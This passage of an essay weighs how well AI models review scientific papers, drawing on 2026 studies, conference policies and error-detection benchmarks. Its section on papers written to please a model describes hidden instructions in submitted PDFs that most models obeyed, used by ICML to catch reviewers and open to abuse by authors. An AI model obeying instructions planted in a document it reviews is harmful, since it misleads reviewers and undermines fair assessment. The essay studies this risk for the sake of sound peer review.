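The best models now match specialists on some very hard questions. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems from experts in theoretical physics. A leading expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, while physicists from neighbouring specialties would need much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run programs, answered 49 correctly at an average cost of under $3. Without the internet, it answered 46.

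Older physics tests probably understated what models can do. Experts re-graded six of them for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) and found mistakes in each test or its grading, including wrong reference solutions.

*LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 averaged 98.7% on problems in quantum field theory, but that the stronger models sometimes gave a familiar textbook result instead of the one the question asked for. This weakness matters for reviewing because sound application papers often depart from the textbook for a good reason, as the second sepsis team did.

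All these problems also came with a stated question. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists reach a concrete calculation only late in their research, after choosing what to ask. Reviewers also have to choose what to ask. A current model would almost certainly answer correctly if asked whether doctors order antibiotics before they record a sepsis diagnosis, but it is harder to realise that the sepsis paper depends on the answer.

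### AAAI's trial of AI reviews

AAAI ran the first large trial of official AI reviews in autumn 2025. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 main-track papers in full review got one clearly labelled AI review in addition to at least two human ones. The system used OpenAI's GPT-5 and examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn. It could run code and search for related work, and it criticised and revised its own draft. It gave no score or recommendation.

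None of the trial's five stages seems to have specifically checked claims about the field of application, although one of its organisers, Wagstaff, had complained in 2012 that machine learning researchers neglect the fields their data come from. The correctness stage covered equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables. The system searched the literature mainly to judge a paper's novelty and find missing comparisons, rather than to check its clinical claims.

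In 5,834 survey responses, authors, reviewers and chairs rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in identifying technical errors. They also found AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors themselves. Among reviewers and chairs, 46.6% agreed that the AI review raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught. Shallow understanding of context and domain was among the five most common complaints in the written comments. The survey was voluntary and collected opinions, so it doesn't measure how many errors the reviews caught.

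Biswas and colleagues therefore also used a language model to plant 783 errors in papers from AAAI's previous conference. The full system found 63.9% of them, compared with 42.9% for GPT-5 with a single prompt. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and a similar system with a current model would probably do better.

Of the reviewers and chairs who responded to the survey, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. It isn't obvious how high this figure should be, because many reviews would have given them no reason to change their minds.

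The trial could also have harmed sound papers. AAAI rejects some papers after the first phase, before their authors can respond, and the people making that decision could read the AI reviews. If an AI review had called the second sepsis team's exclusions a source of bias, the paper might have been rejected before the team could explain them.

### What NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR allow

In a 2026 experiment, NeurIPS is testing AI as an assistant to human reviewers. It randomly assigns each participating reviewer's papers to one of three conditions: no AI, a language model with little guidance on how to use it, or a language model with more structured guidance. Authors and reviewers must consent. Area chairs rate the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. This is a good way to compare reviews in general, but most area chairs are machine learning researchers and might not notice whether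 a review caught a false clinical claim. NeurIPS would need physicians to rate the reviews of medical papers.

NeurIPS reviewers may not use language models outside the experiment. The Evaluations and Datasets track bans them completely, so a reviewer there who doubts the labels in a collection of X-rays may not ask a model about them. NeurIPS does give reviewers in that track an automated report on whether a dataset's documentation is complete.

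ICML divided its reviewers between two policies on language models in 2026. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, explain that Policy A bans the models, while Policy B lets reviewers use them to understand a paper and its background and to polish their writing. These reviewers may not ask a model what a paper's strengths and weaknesses are or what points to raise.

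Policy B could help the second sepsis team, because a puzzled reviewer may ask a model why a study would leave out patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. But the same reviewer may not ask what a physician would find wrong with the first team's paper, though that question is the most likely to reveal the problem with the antibiotic orders.

Some ICML reviewers used AI after agreeing not to. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference's organisers hid instructions in the submitted PDFs telling any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They caught 795 reviews that broke the agreement, about 1% of all reviews, and rejected 497 papers linked to those reviewers. The method mainly catches people who paste a model's output without editing it.

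At ICLR the share may have been much higher. Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that 21% of ICLR's 2026 reviews were fully AI-generated, or about 16,000 of 76,139 (cited in Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*). Detection software makes mistakes, so the figure is uncertain. ICLR has since begun requiring reviewers to write an initial self-report without AI, which the organisers can compare with the final review.

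### Tests with known errors

Two early tests gave poor results that no longer describe current models. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced one of them, SPOT, which contains 91 real errors from 83 papers in several sciences. Each error had been acknowledged by the paper's authors or had led to a retraction, and the best model originally found 21.1% of them.

In 2026, Jayaram and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on SPOT's 29 errors in equations and proofs from mathematics and computer science. The model alone found 16 of them (55.2%). Google's reviewing tool, which splits a paper into parts and uses more computation on the difficult ones, found 26 (89.7%). Jayaram and colleagues graded more leniently than the original researchers, accepting any description logically equivalent to the known error, so not all of the improvement comes from better models. The new scores do not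 cover SPOT's errors in other sciences.

The other early test, *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), used language models to insert 713 errors in papers from ICML 2025, each of which invalidated one of the paper's main claims. The best model, GPT-5, included the faulty passage among the ten it ranked most suspicious 39.1% of the time, and among its top three 19.2% of the time. These scores are also out of date, but the gap between them still matters because a longer list can catch more errors while giving reviewers more false leads.

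*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested a skill closer to a reviewer's judgement. The researchers took experiment designs from published machine learning papers and made a second version of each with one methodological flaw, typically by changing about 2% of the text. A model saw each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and scored only if it chose the sounder version both times. Random guessing would score 25%. On 1,858 pairs, Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 77.9% and its Fable 5 about 79%, counting Opus 5's answers where Fable 5 declined to answer.

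Those scores probably understate how well the models judge ordinary flaws, because the researchers removed pairs that several models found easy. Human checkers also estimated that only 86% of the pairs were valid. But the reasons for the mistakes are worrying for application papers. Models often preferred a flawed design because its description was more specific, more open or closer to common practice. In one case, a model noticed that the flawed design leaked information but chose it anyway because the description disclosed the leak. Models might favor the first sepsis team for similar reasons, since it discloses its antibiotic orders and the second team's exclusions are unconventional.

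The most detailed test appeared in November 2026. For *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), the researchers planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics preprints and 15 machine learning ones and tried twelve reviewing systems. The two best were GPT-5.5 with long, detailed instructions and Skepthical, the team's own system, which combines models from three companies, runs calculations and always fetches the cited papers. They found these shares of the errors:

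| Type of error | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | Skepthical, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, machine learning | Skepthical, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented citations | 18.2% | 46.7% | 57.8% | 53.3% |
| Numbers | 79.5% | 80.0% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| Mathematics | 75.6% | 73.8% | 91.1% | 77.8% |
| General, such as contradictions | 72.7% | 82.2% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| All | 61.3% | 70.6% | 81.1% | 76.7% |

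GPT-5.5 was about three times as good at catching misrepresented citations in machine learning as in astrophysics. Some of the machine learning errors were easier, but Zubeldia and colleagues also think the models have better knowledge of the machine learning literature. An AI reviewer may therefore be weaker in the same fields as the human reviewers it is supposed to help. Fetching the cited papers made up for much of this weakness in astrophysics, but only when the system forced the model to fetch them. A coding agent with access to arXiv never fetched any papers.

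Instructions also made a large difference. Given only a one-sentence request for a referee report, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9% of the astrophysics errors and GPT-5.5 found 60.5%. A reviewer who secretly pastes a paper into a chatbot may get a much worse check than these systems can provide.

The audit also counted false alarms on the original papers. A panel of language models, helped by software checks, judged 2.8% of Skepthical's criticisms clearly false in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning, compared with 3.4% and 13% for GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions. Criticisms of mathematics were the least reliable. Across the leading systems, 67% of the mathematical criticisms of machine learning papers were false.

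These are good results for errors that a reader can find in the text and check by calculation or by looking up a reference. The audit left out missing controls, the adequacy of experiments and interpretive judgement because they are hard to score. The leakage from antibiotic orders in the sepsis paper is the kind of error it left out. The paper's arithmetic is right, its references may be accurate and its sections agree with one another, so a system could catch every type of error in the table and still miss the leakage.

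### Criticisms judged by specialists

The best evidence on domain judgement comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). Forty-five scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, 14 of them in the health sciences, from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and the rest from three AI models, which could also read the supplementary files and code. The scientists rated whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had supported it.

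GPT-5.2's criticisms passed all three tests 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the human reviewer whom the scientists rated best on each paper. This is impressive because journals choose reviewers who know the field, which machine learning conferences often fail to do. But each model was limited to about five criticisms per paper, while the humans had no limit. Kim and colleagues think this put the models at a disadvantage, but it may also have kept them from adding minor points that would have lowered their scores.

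GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct less often than those of the best human reviewer (86.2% versus 92.3%). If each AI review contains five criticisms, and each independently has an 86.2% chance of being correct, about half of the reviews will contain at least one incorrect criticism (1 − 0.862⁵ = 52%). Limited knowledge of a subfield's methods was among the main causes of incorrect criticisms.

Together, the three models also missed 40.8% of the human criticisms that had passed all three tests. Adding more models would not easily fix this, because the models' criticisms overlapped far more than those of human reviewers. However, 26% of the AI criticisms were new, and most of those were correct. All three models are now out of date, and current ones may have better knowledge of the subfields. The study did not include law.

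### Facts outside the manuscript

Doctors often order antibiotics before they confirm sepsis, and this is common knowledge in medicine. A current model would probably object to using those orders as an input if it had the list of inputs and was told to look for signs that doctors already suspected the condition. Local practice is harder for a model to know. One hospital may record the diagnosis at the bedside and another after the patient has left, and it's possible that neither has published anything about it. Lawyers have similar local knowledge about how a particular court drafts its judgments.

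Neither an AI reviewer nor a physician from another hospital would know the local practice. The physician would know from experience that hospitals differ and could ask the authors about it. An AI reviewer can be instructed to include that question in its review.

Legal facts also change after a model's training ends. The training data for AAAI's model ended in September 2024, about a year before the reviews. If a court overruled a case in between, the model could learn about it only by searching, and AAAI instructed it to search for related research rather than current law.

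### Papers written to please a model

Authors will learn what AI reviewers like. NeurIPS forbids hidden instructions to a model, but warns reviewers of a "gray zone" in which authors adjust their text to get a favourable AI review. In ICML's tests before the submission deadline, most models followed hidden instructions more than 80% of the time. ICML used them to catch reviewers who used AI, but dishonest authors could use them to get praise. Software can search for hidden text, but it can't easily tell honest explanation from wording chosen to please a model.

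The mistakes in *Tampered ML* suggest what such wording might look like. The first sepsis team could add a precise paragraph explaining that every input dates from before the twelve-hour mark, in line with standard practice. This would be true, and it might make a model less likely to question the antibiotic orders. AAAI kept its exact prompts secret to make this kind of tailoring harder, but authors can still test drafts on any public model. Such testing can also help honest authors find their own mistakes. In a survey of ICML authors who had tried Google's tool before submitting, 31% of the 733 respondents said they had run new experiments as a result.

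### Confidentiality and responsibility

Uploading a submission to an ordinary chatbot could expose unpublished work that authors entrusted to the conference. AAAI had an agreement that OpenAI would not store the papers or reviews. NeurIPS allows only the model it provides. ICML's Policy B requires tools that do not train on the papers and that limit how long they keep them, although the organisers admit they cannot realistically enforce this.

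Many authors object to AI reviewing even with such protections. About half of the 74 respondents to an ICML survey said they would require a review without AI for their own papers. A conference that respects this choice cannot check every paper with a model, and a team that wants to avoid questions about its data could opt out.

It is also unclear who answers for an AI reviewer's judgement. ICML holds reviewers responsible for everything in their reviews, including anything a model helped them write. But a machine learning researcher who copies a clinical objection from a model cannot defend it if the authors disagree. The LessWrong essay *AI's Latest Casualty* argues that peer review breaks down when nobody can trace a judgement to an accountable person. With an official AI review, readers at least know that a model wrote it, but somebody still has to decide whether its objections are right.

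Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model reads every application paper and finds 60% of the serious domain errors, but area chairs act on only 40% of those findings because none of the reviewers can confirm them. Review then stops 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of the errors, the same share as in the earlier example with one physician reviewing every paper. If a physician confirmed the model's correct findings and area chairs then acted on 80% of them, review would stop 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%.

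Confirming an objection takes much less time than reviewing a paper, especially if the model has to quote the study supporting it, as Skepthical's citation check does. The physician could also reject mistaken objections before they count against a sound paper. To find errors the model missed, the physician would still need the paper's list of inputs and a description of how the authors chose their patients.
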